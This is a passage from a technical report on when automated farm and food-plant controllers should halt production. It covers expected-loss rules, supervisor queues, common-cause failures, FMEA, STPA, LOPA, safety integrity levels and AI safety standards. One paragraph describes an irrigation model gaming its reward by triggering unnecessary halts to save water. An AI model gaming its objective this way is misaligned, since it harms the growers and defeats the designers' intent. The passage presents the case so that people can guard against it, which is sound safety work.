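These preparations also determine whether the power to halt can be used in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Suppose an egg company ventilates thirty houses through one supplier's software. The director can legally order the software off at any time, but if nobody on the farms can run the fans by hand, she cannot do so without risking the flocks. Manual panels would let her give the order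 more safely, provided that the staff have practised using them.

Reduced service has drawbacks too. A bottling line running at half speed still fills suspect bottles. Extra valves and backup controls cost money that a small farm may not have. A fault in the main software may also affect the reduced mode if both run on the same computer. Reduced service works best where the controller can isolate the faulty part, or where slowing the process greatly reduces the danger.

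### A rule for the wait

None of the four positions covers what a controller should do while it waits for an answer. Published rules for AI agents mostly omit this too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a set budget, but this rule doesn't account for harm that occurs before the person replies.

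*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) comes closer by assigning a penalty to deferral. It adds the expected penalty for a robot's errors to the penalty for the decisions the robot hands over, then chooses the confidence threshold that minimizes the total. The robot should act on every prediction if the penalty for an error is small relative to that for a deferral, and defer often if it is twenty times as large. But the formula gives every deferral the same fixed penalty, even though the harm from deferring in a barn grows by the minute, and it ignores failures of whatever takes over.

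A rule for halts needs four quantities:

- q is the probability that the danger is real.
- w is the wait for a human answer.
- D(w) is the damage from running through the wait if the danger is real.
- S(w) is the loss from standing still for the same time.

If the controller asks first and keeps running, it causes damage only when the danger is real, so the expected loss is q × D(w). If it halts first and then asks, the process stands still for the whole wait whether or not the danger is real, so the loss is S(w). Once the answer arrives, both choices lead to the same place. The process stops if the danger is real and runs if it is not. Only the wait differs, so halting first is better when

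S(w) < q × D(w)

Dividing both sides by D(w) shows that the controller should halt first only if its confidence, q, is greater than S(w) ÷ D(w).

The rule assumes that the human answers correctly and that the halt prevents the damage. If a halt works only half the time, because the break in a pipe may be on the wrong side of the valve, the right-hand side of the inequality should be half as large. The rule also assumes that standing time does the same harm whenever it occurs. If the danger is real, repairs will keep the process idle even after the answer, and each additional hour may do more harm than the last to a crop already short of water.

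### A burst main and a hot barn

The following figures are illustrative, with all losses in the same currency.

| Case | q | w | D(w) | S(w) | q × D(w) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected burst main, ordinary day | 0.3 | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 20 | 1,500 | Halt, then ask |
| Suspected fan fault, hot barn | 0.05 | 30 minutes | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | Keep running and ask |
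| Suspected burst main, last farm in a queue | 0.3 | 20 hours | 20,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | Keep running and ask |

On an ordinary day, a sudden pressure drop suggests that a main has burst on a vegetable farm. Half an hour of escaping water could wash out a track and flood a packing shed, while half an hour without irrigation hardly affects the crop. The controller should close the valve and then message the manager. The expected harm from closing the valve is only 0.4 percent of the harm from leaving a burst main open (20 ÷ 5,000), so closing it is justified if the probability of a burst is just over 0.4 percent.

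In the barn, the controller's readings indicate a possible electrical fault in the ventilation system that could start a fire, but stopping all the fans would probably kill the birds before anyone responded. The same division, 100,000 ÷ 40,000, gives 2.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, the controller should not stop all the fans even if the fault is certain. A more accurate detector would not change this, so the farmer would gain more from backup fans, which lower S, or from having someone close enough to respond quickly.

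The same calculation covers reduced service. Each option's expected loss is the loss from the lost service plus q times the damage that could still occur, and the best option has the smallest total. If the controller can cut the power to only the one suspect fan out of ten, the loss from heat stress is 500 and the possible damage is 2,000, so the expected loss is 500 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 600. Isolating the fan is therefore better than running all ten, which has an expected loss of 2,000, or stopping them all, which has a loss of 100,000.

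Requiring a human to restart the water can change the answer for the burst main. Suppose the manager replies within half an hour, but a technician needs another twenty hours to come and reopen the valve, and the crop loses 8,000 in that time. If the main has burst, someone has to come anyway, and halting first adds only about 20 to the loss. If the alarm is false, halting first loses about 8,000. The expected loss from halting first is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 8,000 = 5,606, compared with 1,500 from leaving the water on while waiting. The controller should therefore keep the water on unless the manager can reopen the valve remotely.

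### Four hundred requests at once

The wait grows quickly when one person supervises many sites. If a shock makes 400 farm controllers each send a request to the same supervisor, and each request takes her three minutes, she needs 20 hours to answer them all. If she works ten hours a day and takes a fourteen-hour break, the last farm gets its answer after 34 hours.

Even with the 20-hour figure, the last vegetable farm in the queue should keep its water on, which is the opposite of the right choice on an ordinary day. The damage from a burst levels off at 20,000 because, once the track and the shed are ruined, there is little else for the water to damage. The loss from halting the farm keeps growing and reaches 8,000. This exceeds the expected damage from a burst, which is 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000.

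The tenth farm in the queue gets its answer after half an hour, so the ordinary-day figures still apply and it should halt. Two farms with identical pumps, crops and pressure readings can therefore need opposite responses because of their places in the queue. Their controllers cannot calculate the right response from local measurements alone, so the supervisor's system would have to send each of them an estimated waiting time, or the owners would have to programme in a pessimistic estimate for use when communications fail.

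A controller could also close the valve for a few hours and reopen it if nobody replies. This is a reasonable hedge when the wait is uncertain, but a poor choice when the last farm knows it will wait about 20 hours. The damage from a real burst would still reach 20,000 after the valve reopened, so the farm would lose several hours of irrigation for no benefit.

The last farm's result depends on treating a burst as a leak that leaves the crop with most of its water. If a burst cut off the water entirely, halting would do the crop no further harm in that case, and the expected loss from halting would fall to 0.7 × 8,000 = 5,600. That is slightly less than 6,000, so the farm should halt after all. With margins this small, nobody should rely on the formula alone.

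Shortening the queue is usually more useful than refining the estimates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the placement of human approval as an optimisation problem. In its model, a is the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The best share is

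a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. In its example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, people should review about a fifth of the actions. When errors don't spread, the answer is simpler: review everything if h is greater than c, and otherwise nothing.

The model assigns a fixed cost to each review, but in a queue each request also delays everyone behind it. The first of the 400 requests adds three minutes to the wait of 399 other farms, almost 20 hours in total. If half of the controllers have cases clear enough to follow preset instructions without asking, the longest wait falls from about 20 hours to ten.

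### When the person gives the wrong answer

Suppose the supervisor sometimes mistakes a real danger for a false alarm, with probability m, and nobody discovers the error until the damage has reached its maximum. In those cases halting first only postpones the damage, because she restarts the process. The condition for halting first becomes

S(w) < q × (1 − m) × D(w)

This hardly matters for the burst main on an ordinary day. Even if she misses half of the real bursts, the right-hand side is 750, still far above 20. In closer cases it can change the decision. If standing still cost 1,200 instead of 20, halting first would be justified with a perfect supervisor, because 1,200 is less than 1,500, but not with one who missed a quarter of real bursts, because the right-hand side would fall to 1,125.

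A supervisor's unreliability is therefore a reason to use some other arrangement instead of halting and then asking her. One option is to keep the valve closed until someone has inspected the pipe, if the crop can last that long.

She may also make the opposite mistake and keep a healthy process stopped. The loss is large but about the same whether the controller halted the process first or waited for her decision, so it has little effect on the comparison.

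Her errors may depend on what the controller has already done. If she finds the valve closed, she may take that as evidence of a burst, an example of the over-reliance Thapa and colleagues describe. If she always agrees with the controller, asking her first causes a loss of q × D(w) and provides no new information. The farm would then do better to let the controller decide alone or to give her an independent source of evidence.

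### When many sites receive the same false signal

The value of q usually comes from experience with separate incidents. If three in ten pressure alarms over the past few years turned out to be real bursts, q is set at 0.3. But when 400 farms report a pressure drop in the same minute, 400 pipes are very unlikely to have burst independently. A faulty software update might explain the reports, in which case q is close to zero on every farm. After an earthquake, q might be close to one. Each controller would still use 0.3 unless it received information about the other farms.

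Lowering q doesn't always change the choice. If q fell to 0.01, the ordinary-day farm would still do better to halt for half an hour, because it would lose 20 by halting and an expected 50 by running. The last farm in the queue would have a much stronger reason to keep running, because its expected loss from running would be 200, while halting would mean a certain loss of 8,000.

Even where the average is right, a shared cause makes the total loss much less predictable. If 400 farms with the last farm's figures keep running and their dangers are independent, about 120 suffer a burst and the total loss is close to 2.4 million. If one cause makes all the dangers real or all of them false, the average loss is still 2.4 million, but there is a 30 percent chance of losing 8 million and a 70 percent chance of losing nothing. Halting everywhere costs 3.2 million for certain. A region that could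 not recover from losing 8 million might sensibly choose to halt, although the rule favours running because it considers only averages.

The loss from standing still, S, is also larger for each farm when many stop, because neighbours can no longer help. Thapa and colleagues warn that automatic protective systems located together may reinforce a disruption instead of damping it. On a shared irrigation main, for example, closing one farm's valve raises the pressure for its neighbours. If their controllers respond to high pressure by closing valves, the closures can spread along the whole main.

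A shared signal can make human review faster. Once the supervisor has traced the pressure readings to a bad update, she can answer all 400 requests together, which might take minutes instead of 20 hours. But a single mistake by her would affect all 400 farms. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that checks which share a data source or a model may fail together. If the supervisor's screen displays the same faulty readings that the controllers used, her approval adds no independent check. To verify the readings, she could phone three farms and ask someone at each to look at the pipe.

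### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule adds up losses as though money could compensate for all of them, but it can't compensate for a worker's death. A machine should therefore make a protective stop whenever a person is in its path, without first estimating what the delay will cost.

Other irreversible harms are harder to classify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility above every other criterion, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires human confirmation before any irreversible action. This rule works when a controller proposes to cut off a barn's ventilation, but it works less well at a milk plant with suspected contamination, where the irreversible harm comes from continuing. A controller that requested permission to stop the lorries, but let them leave while it waited, would follow the rule and still put people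 at risk.

The test has to cover both halting and continuing. Before comparing expected losses, the owner can rule out any option that might cause unacceptable permanent harm during the wait. In the milk plant, this rules out dispatching the suspect bottles but still permits filling and storing them. In the hot barn, it rules out stopping all the fans. The owner can then use the formula to choose among the remaining options.

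Sometimes no option is safe. If smoke appears in a full poultry house, running the fans may feed a fire, and stopping them may suffocate the birds. Waiting for someone to decide could be just as harmful. The farmer has to set priorities in advance, with advice from a vet and the fire service, and put the safety of anyone inside the house first.

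## Failure-mode analysis for a controller that can stop production

A farmer can set priorities for a smoke-filled poultry house only if someone thought of the smoke beforehand. Engineers have several methods for listing what can go wrong in a system, and an owner can apply them to a controller that can stop production. Such a controller can miss a necessary stop or make a harmful one. Safety engineers usually begin with missed stops, so using these methods to identify harmful stops as well takes some care.

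### Starting from the parts or from the process

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the subject of the international standard IEC 60812, a team lists each component, every way it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system and how anyone would find out. Many teams then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A soil probe stuck on "wet" might score 7 × 4 × 8 = 224, because the controller would quietly stop watering. A valve jammed shut might score 7 × 3 × 2 = 42, because the flow meter would show the fault at once.

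These scores are rough. A rare, obvious fault that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance with a 4 in every column scores 64, so a team that worked strictly down the list would fix the nuisance first.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), described in IEC 61882, starts from what the process should be doing. The team goes through the process section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to quantities such as flow and pressure. "No flow" prompts the team to ask what happens when the pump stops. "Reverse flow" may reveal a hazard that a list of parts would not. If a farm mixes fertiliser into its irrigation water, stopping the pump can let the water in a sloping pipe run backwards and carry the fertiliser into the well. The remedy is a non-return valve. The results of a HAZOP depend heavily on who takes part,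 because the guide words only prompt people to remember or imagine such hazards.

### Counting the layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) adds rough numbers. The team estimates how often a dangerous event starts, then multiplies that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure.

Suppose sewage overflows into a farm's canal once every two years, and the water authority's telephone warning fails to reach the grower one time in ten. Without any other safeguard, contaminated water reaches the salad crop 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. If the owner will accept once in 1,000 years, an automatic intake valve may fail to close no more than once in every 50 times it is needed.

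The same method works for a harmful stop if the team treats the stop as the starting event. Suppose a controller wrongly stops the frost sprinklers on a freezing night once in five years. A low-pressure alarm fails to wake the grower one time in ten, and a standby pump fails to start one time in ten. The grower then loses the blossom 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years.

That result depends on the safeguards being independent. If the faulty controller also sends the alarm, the alarm may fail with it and should not count as a safeguard. If the phone network is down across the region, only the standby pump is left, and the grower loses the blossom in one wrong stop out of ten instead of one out of a hundred.

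The starting frequencies can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas also object to applying such probabilities to software, because software does what its instructions specify every time the same conditions arise, rather than failing at random as a worn bearing does.

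### Stops that no broken part explains

Leveson and Thomas's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. In two of their examples, stopping causes harm.

The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that the leg sensors would produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody included this in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

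The other example comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices, working as designed, disabled them. The ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived. The incident was also a small systemic shock, because one unforeseen condition stopped many machines at once and there were too few people to restart them.

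Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that older techniques overlook flawed requirements like these. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise think the most consequential weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come more from design than from outright malfunction.

In the first of STPA's four steps, the team agrees on the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. A loss can be anything the people concerned find unacceptable, including the loss of a service. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists "Unable to produce chemical X" as a hazard alongside a toxic release in a training exercise about a chemical reactor. Treating lost production as a hazard is useful for farms and food plants because the analysis then includes it from the start.

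The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. For an irrigation pump, it might run from the water authority through the farm manager and the scheduling software to the controller beside the pump. The diagram may show that the authority and the software can both order a stop, but that neither receives information about the other's orders.

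Next, the team examines each command for the four kinds of error that Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out. Here they are for the command to close a canal intake, with invented examples:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | Sewage flows past and the intake stays open |
| The controller gives the command when it does harm | Harmless silt colours the water, and the intake closes in a heatwave |
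| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The intake closes before the pump has stopped, and the pump runs dry |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The intake reopens while sewage is still passing, or stays shut for days after the water is clean |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a procedure for checking, in each context, whether giving the command is hazardous and whether withholding it is. For a farm that uses one pump for irrigation and frost protection, the team might combine "main burst" or "main intact" with "frost" or "no frost". In three of the four combinations, the answer is fairly clear. With a burst main on a frosty night, however, stopping the pump lets frost kill the blossom, and running it floods the packing shed. The procedure reveals this conflict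 without resolving it, but the owner learns about it before it happens and can, for instance, buy a valve that isolates the packing shed.

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur, from bad sensor readings to faulty requirements. It also looks for cases where the controller gives the right command but nothing happens.

STPA provides no probabilities, so an owner can't use it to decide whether to spend more on preventing a wrong forecast than on preventing a sticking valve. Leveson and Thomas also chose their examples to support their own method. For a farm, the practical approach is probably to use STPA to find harmful stops and LOPA to judge which safeguards are worth buying, while treating any number assigned to software with some suspicion.

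### Integrity levels and what they leave out

The valve in the sewage example may fail on no more than one occasion in 50. Engineers express such a target as a safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For a safeguard that a plant needs only rarely, at most about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed |
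|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The valve therefore needs SIL 1, towards the more reliable end of the band. For safeguards in constant or frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. It also sets requirements for how engineers design and test the system, because a failure rate alone is a poor measure of design mistakes. IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants, including food and drink factories.

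A safety integrity level (SIL) covers only failures to act in real danger. A valve that closed for no reason every night could in principle meet the failure probability required for SIL 3. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips but lets them choose the figure. An owner who asks a supplier for "a SIL 2 shutdown" is therefore asking only for protection against missed stops, and still needs to negotiate a limit on false ones.

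IEC 61508 does not require the safe state to be a stop. It defines a safety function as one intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state", as quoted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. In a poultry house, that function could be to keep air moving, and then an unwanted halt would be the dangerous failure. But functional safety deals mainly with harm to people and the environment, and only in some cases with damage to products or equipment, so a flock's ventilation is unlikely to be treated as a safety function unless the owner asks for it.

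The farm machinery standard, ISO 25119, grades the safety-related parts of control systems from "a" to "e". Designers choose the necessary grade by asking how badly a fault could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they could avoid the harm. The standard covers tractors and other mobile machinery, so it does not cover a fixed pump or a barn fan. When nobody is in the driver's seat, it is also harder to judge how easily people could avoid harm.

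Food plants use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A team at the plant identifies the biological, chemical and physical hazards in a food and the steps at which the plant can control them. For each of those steps, the team sets a measurable limit, a way of monitoring it and an action to take when the process crosses the limit. The team also checks that the plan works and keeps records. A milk pasteuriser, for example, may have to hold milk at 72 °C for 15 seconds. If the milk is too cool, a valve automatically sends it back for reheating, without anyone's approval. The pasteuriser keeps running, so this protective action is much smaller than a shutdown.

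HACCP deals with whether food is safe to eat, and lost supply does not count as a hazard. A dairy could shut for a week, force farmers to pour away their milk and still comply fully with its HACCP plan. The dairy needs a separate analysis of the harm a closure does.

### One irrigation controller, fault by fault

The following analysis is for an orchard that pumps water from a canal. Its pump and sprinklers also protect the blossom from frost in April. A local controller runs the pump, and a learned model on the site computer sets the schedule and can order a halt. The entries are illustrative.

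| Fault | Effect | Detection | Fallback | Is stopping the safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil sensor stuck on "wet" | The pump never starts and the trees slowly dry out | The reading doesn't change after a hot day, or a second probe disagrees | Ignore the probe and water by timetable | For a day or so in summer, but not through a dry spell |
| Lost link to the site computer | The pump receives no new schedule and no stop command | A regular "still connected" signal stops arriving | Follow the last approved timetable, with a daily limit on water | For an evening in June; no during frost |
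| Wrong forecast | The model cancels watering before a dry week, or leaves the pump off on a freezing night | An on-site thermometer and rain gauge disagree with the forecast | Let the local thermometer start the sprinklers | No, because the forecast has already caused a harmful stop |
| Bad software update | The controller reads 18 percent moisture as 0.18 and keeps watering, or it freezes | Try the update on one pump and compare its commands with the old version's | Restore the old version, or run the pump by hand | For a short time in summer; no during frost |
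| Compromised command | An attacker stops the pump during frost or floods the orchard | The command exceeds preset limits or comes from an unknown sender | Cut remote access and run within local limits | Usually no: close the connection, not the pump |
| Model faced with unfamiliar weather | The model misjudges how much water the trees need in a hot, dry wind | Readings fall outside the range in its training data, or a simple water calculation disagrees | Use the simple calculation and call the grower | Usually no |
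| Valve that does not close on command | A burst main keeps flowing while the controller treats it as shut | The flow meter still shows water moving | Switch off the pump or close a second valve | Yes, unless the sprinklers are protecting blossom |

On most days, a jammed valve is the only one of these faults that should make the controller stop the water. During a frost, the controller should keep the water running even with a jammed valve. It therefore has to detect whether it is irrigating or protecting against frost, and a local thermometer is a better source for this than a forecast, which it might lose.

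An FMEA would readily find the stuck sensor and the valve. It could easily miss the wrong forecast and the unfamiliar weather, because in both cases all the farm's equipment is working. STPA is more likely to find these two, since each leads to a stop command in the wrong context.

The fallbacks are mostly simple: a timetable, a thermometer and a hand switch. They will water the orchard less efficiently than the model does, but they don't need the model, the forecast or the network. Several still need electricity. The grower also has to test them, because a hand switch that nobody has turned for six years may not work.

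### Missed stops against spurious trips

A designer who worries about missed stops can add sensors. How much they help depends on how many of them must agree before the controller acts. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in one safe month out of ten, and misses one real danger in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Probability of a spurious trip in a safe month | Probability of missing a real danger |
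|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Either of two can stop the process | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.028 | 0.0003 |

Suppose two independent sensors each miss a danger with probability 0.01 and trip falsely with probability 0.1. If either sensor can stop the process, the probability of missing a danger falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the probability of a false trip rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If both must agree, a false trip requires two simultaneous errors, but a single faulty sensor can block a necessary stop.

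With two-out-of-three voting, a spurious trip requires at least two of the three sensors to give false alarms at once. If the sensors err independently and each has a 0.1 probability of a false alarm, the probability of a spurious trip is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If each has a 0.01 probability of missing a real danger, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.0003 that the system misses it. Engineers like two-out-of-three voting because it makes both errors less likely than a single sensor does.

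The best arrangement depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. Suppose real danger occurs in one month out of a hundred, and ignore the price of the sensors. Requiring two sensors to agree then gives the lowest average loss if a missed danger causes less than about 90 times the loss of a spurious trip. Above that ratio, two-out-of-three voting is better. Letting either of two sensors stop the process is best only when the ratio exceeds about 81,000. That might be the case for a machine that could crush a worker, but it hardly ever is for a pump. In a hot poultry house, the spurious trip may cause the greater loss.

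### When every sensor is wrong together

These figures assume independent errors, but three probes on one farm may come from the same factory, run the same software and share a power supply.

Suppose that, with probability 0.001, a shared fault makes all the sensors miss a real danger, and that otherwise each misses it independently with probability 0.009. Each sensor still misses the danger about one time in a hundred, but the probability that a two-out-of-three system misses it rises to about 0.0012, from 0.0003 if all misses were independent. If either of two sensors can stop the process, the probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring either figure below 0.001.

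Shared faults also make redundant sensors less effective at preventing false alarms. If a shared fault sets off every sensor in 1 percent of months, and each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 9 percent of the other months, then requiring two sensors to agree allows spurious trips in about 1.8 percent of months. The figure would be about 1 percent if the sensors had the same overall false-alarm rate but failed independently.

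A shock that affects many farms makes the problem much larger. Suppose 400 farms each use two-out-of-three voting and have a 0.028 probability of a spurious trip in a given month. If the trips are independent, about 11 farms stop by mistake in an average month, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all the farms use the same forecast service, and in one month out of a hundred it makes an error serious enough to stop every pump. The average number of mistaken stops rises only from about 11 to 15 a month, but all 400 farms stop together in the month of the error.

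Tripling the sensors on each farm would not prevent a halt triggered by the forecast, because that halt does not depend on the farm's sensors. It also would not help if the same condition caused the same error in all three sensors. For example, if harmless silt turned the canal brown, three identical water-quality sensors could all signal for a mistaken halt.

Protection has to come from something the shock doesn't affect in the same way. A bacterial test measures something different from the colour of the water. A local rain gauge can contradict a regional forecast. Suppliers can install an update on a few farms and wait a week before sending it to the rest. These measures all cost money, and a small farm may reasonably decide it can't afford a second kind of sensor. A water authority responsible for 400 farms has a stronger reason to pay for one, since it would bear the consequences of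 a mass halt.

### What a learned model adds

A learned model can degrade without any part wearing out. The international standards report ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two ways this happens. Data drift means that the readings no longer resemble those the model learned from. The season may have changed, or someone may have replaced a sensor with one that has a slightly different voltage. Concept drift means that the right answer to the same readings has changed. If the grower replants an orchard block with thirstier trees, an accurate soil moisture reading of 20 percent may now call for water when it previously did not.

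The errors are also hard to detect. An engineer can trace how a conventional program gets from a reading to a command, but the values inside a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, may be too complex for anyone to analyse or verify. ISO and IEC warn that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A controller that halts production only when its model reports 95 percent confidence is therefore less cautious than it sounds, unless someone has checked that the model is right about 95 percent of the time when it reports that figure.

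Such a model has no established failure rate to use in a LOPA. According to TR 5469, testing can support a statistical estimate of the maximum error for a given range of inputs, but not a hard upper limit. A developer who tests a model on 300 independent dangerous events without a miss can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, which is only the edge of the SIL 2 band. Reaching the edge of SIL 3 takes about 3,000 events without a miss. A canal with three sewage spills a year would take a century to produce 300 events, so developers have to rely on simulated events or data from elsewhere.

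Even then, the estimate holds only if future conditions resemble the tests. A systemic shock is likely to break that assumption, probably on every farm that uses the model. ISO and IEC suggest including rare, high-impact events in test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This helps only with events that someone thought to include, such as foreseeable floods and heatwaves.

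Models can also optimize the wrong objective. TR 5469 describes a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people and learns to follow them, possibly missing important events elsewhere. An irrigation model rewarded for saving water could similarly learn to trigger unnecessary halts because they improve its score. The usual precaution is to check independently whether the model achieved what its designers wanted, for example by inspecting the condition of the trees.

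### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades the use of AI

ISO and IEC note that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Their technical report TR 5469 grades uses of AI by how close the AI comes to a safety function, to help decide how much scrutiny each use needs.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Farm example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A model closes the canal intake when it detects sewage |
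| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A model reports wear in the emergency valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Engineers use a model to set the limits of an automatic pressure switch |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Engineers use a model to design a warning display |
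| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling model overworks a pump, so the thermal cut-out trips more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model predicts apple prices on a separate computer |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III. A Class III model that closes a canal intake by itself therefore has no recognised route to approval. Engineers could still use the same model to predict apple prices, because existing standards are sufficient for any class at level D.

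For a farm, the easiest solution is often to move the model further from the safety function, with a simple, independent device handling protective stops while the model plans the watering. But the scheme grades effects on safety functions, and delivering water on time doesn't normally count as one. A scheduling model that wrongly cancelled a week's irrigation on 400 farms could still be graded level C or D. An owner who relied on the grade alone would miss that harm, which is the one that matters most in a shock.

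TR 5469 offers guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification firm Nemko points out. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. On its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Part 1 is meant for use alongside the existing standards. According to the British standards body BSI, it also covers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

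### Keeping a model within safe limits

TR 5469 describes three designs for containing a model's mistakes, which engineers can combine.

One safeguard is a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble. The backup may be a simpler controller or a power-off switch, and for a barn the choice is critical. The monitor also has to act while the backup can still reach a safe state. If a barn keeps warming for several minutes after the backup fans start, a monitor that waits for a lethal temperature will switch over too late.

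Another design sets fixed limits on the model's commands. In an orchard, the limits might let the model apply 2 to 8 millimetres of water a day. The upper limit prevents flooding, and the lower limit stops the model from halting irrigation completely. This is a simple way to prevent a mass shutdown, provided that a separate device can still stop the pump if a main bursts. If the limits are too tight, however, they largely determine how much water is applied, and the farmer gains little from the model.

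The third design compares several models and lets them vote. The earlier arithmetic applies here because three models trained on the same ten mild springs may all misjudge the same heatwave. ISO and IEC therefore recommend variety in the training data, development teams, hardware and sensors, and want evidence that the models don't share a common cause of failure.

A person can also serve as the monitor, but TR 5469 warns that this may introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because they cannot see why it is going so slowly. A farm manager who overrides a cautious pump controller might be making the same mistake, or might be saving the crop from a faulty controller.

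## Stop, override and restart provisions in technical standards

A farm manager can override a cautiously set pump controller only if its designers gave her a way to do so. Technical standards guide that design choice for many kinds of equipment. Committees of manufacturers, users and safety specialists write the standards, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard for stopping equipment must specify who or what may stop it, who may block the stop, and who may restart it. These rules vary greatly between industries.

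### The emergency stop button

ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the red emergency stop button on machines such as meat slicers and bottling lines. Anyone who can reach the button may press it. The stop overrides every other function, and no start command works until someone resets the button by hand. The reset only makes a restart possible, and a person then has to give a separate start command.

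ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as one that a single human action starts, so a controller cannot start one. The emergency stop button only supplements guards and automatic protective stops, such as the stop a light curtain triggers when someone breaks one of its beams.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The food examples here are illustrations.

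| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The moving parts lose power at once | A conveyor coasts to a standstill |
| 1 | The machine slows under control, then loses power | A cream separator brakes its fast-spinning bowl before the motor switches off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm holds a crate in mid-air |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off, which is a problem for a machine that needs power to stay safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, deals with a robot that would collapse without power, so its safe state is standing still and balanced. The robot enters this state if someone crosses the light curtain, presses the emergency stop or breaks the communication link, and it doesn't move again until an operator acknowledges the stop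 on a control screen. Like this robot and unlike a meat slicer, a poultry house needs power to stay safe, because it relies on fans.

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine, but designers may limit it to one section if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. In a poultry house, a separate button beside each fan would stop only that fan, protecting a worker's hands while the other fans kept supplying the birds with air.

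The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls for an emergency stop in AI systems that need a high level of protection. The stop function, adapted from a standard for industrial robots, should take priority over all others and stay active until someone explicitly confirms the reset. A developer who lets only certain people use it has to justify the restriction in terms of risk. The catalogue also warns that a sudden shutdown can be dangerous, because a threat may persist when the system does nothing. Its remedy is to instruct the users, but instructions would help the manager of a poultry house only if she had another way to ventilate it.

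### Field machines without a driver

ISO 18497 is the main standard for tractors and other field machines that work without direct human control. Its first edition (ISO, 2018) required a machine to sound or show an alarm and go to its safe state when it detected an obstacle in the hazard zone, the area where its movement could injure someone. An operator always had to be able to switch the automation off, at the machine or from a remote station, but only an operator at the machine could switch it on.

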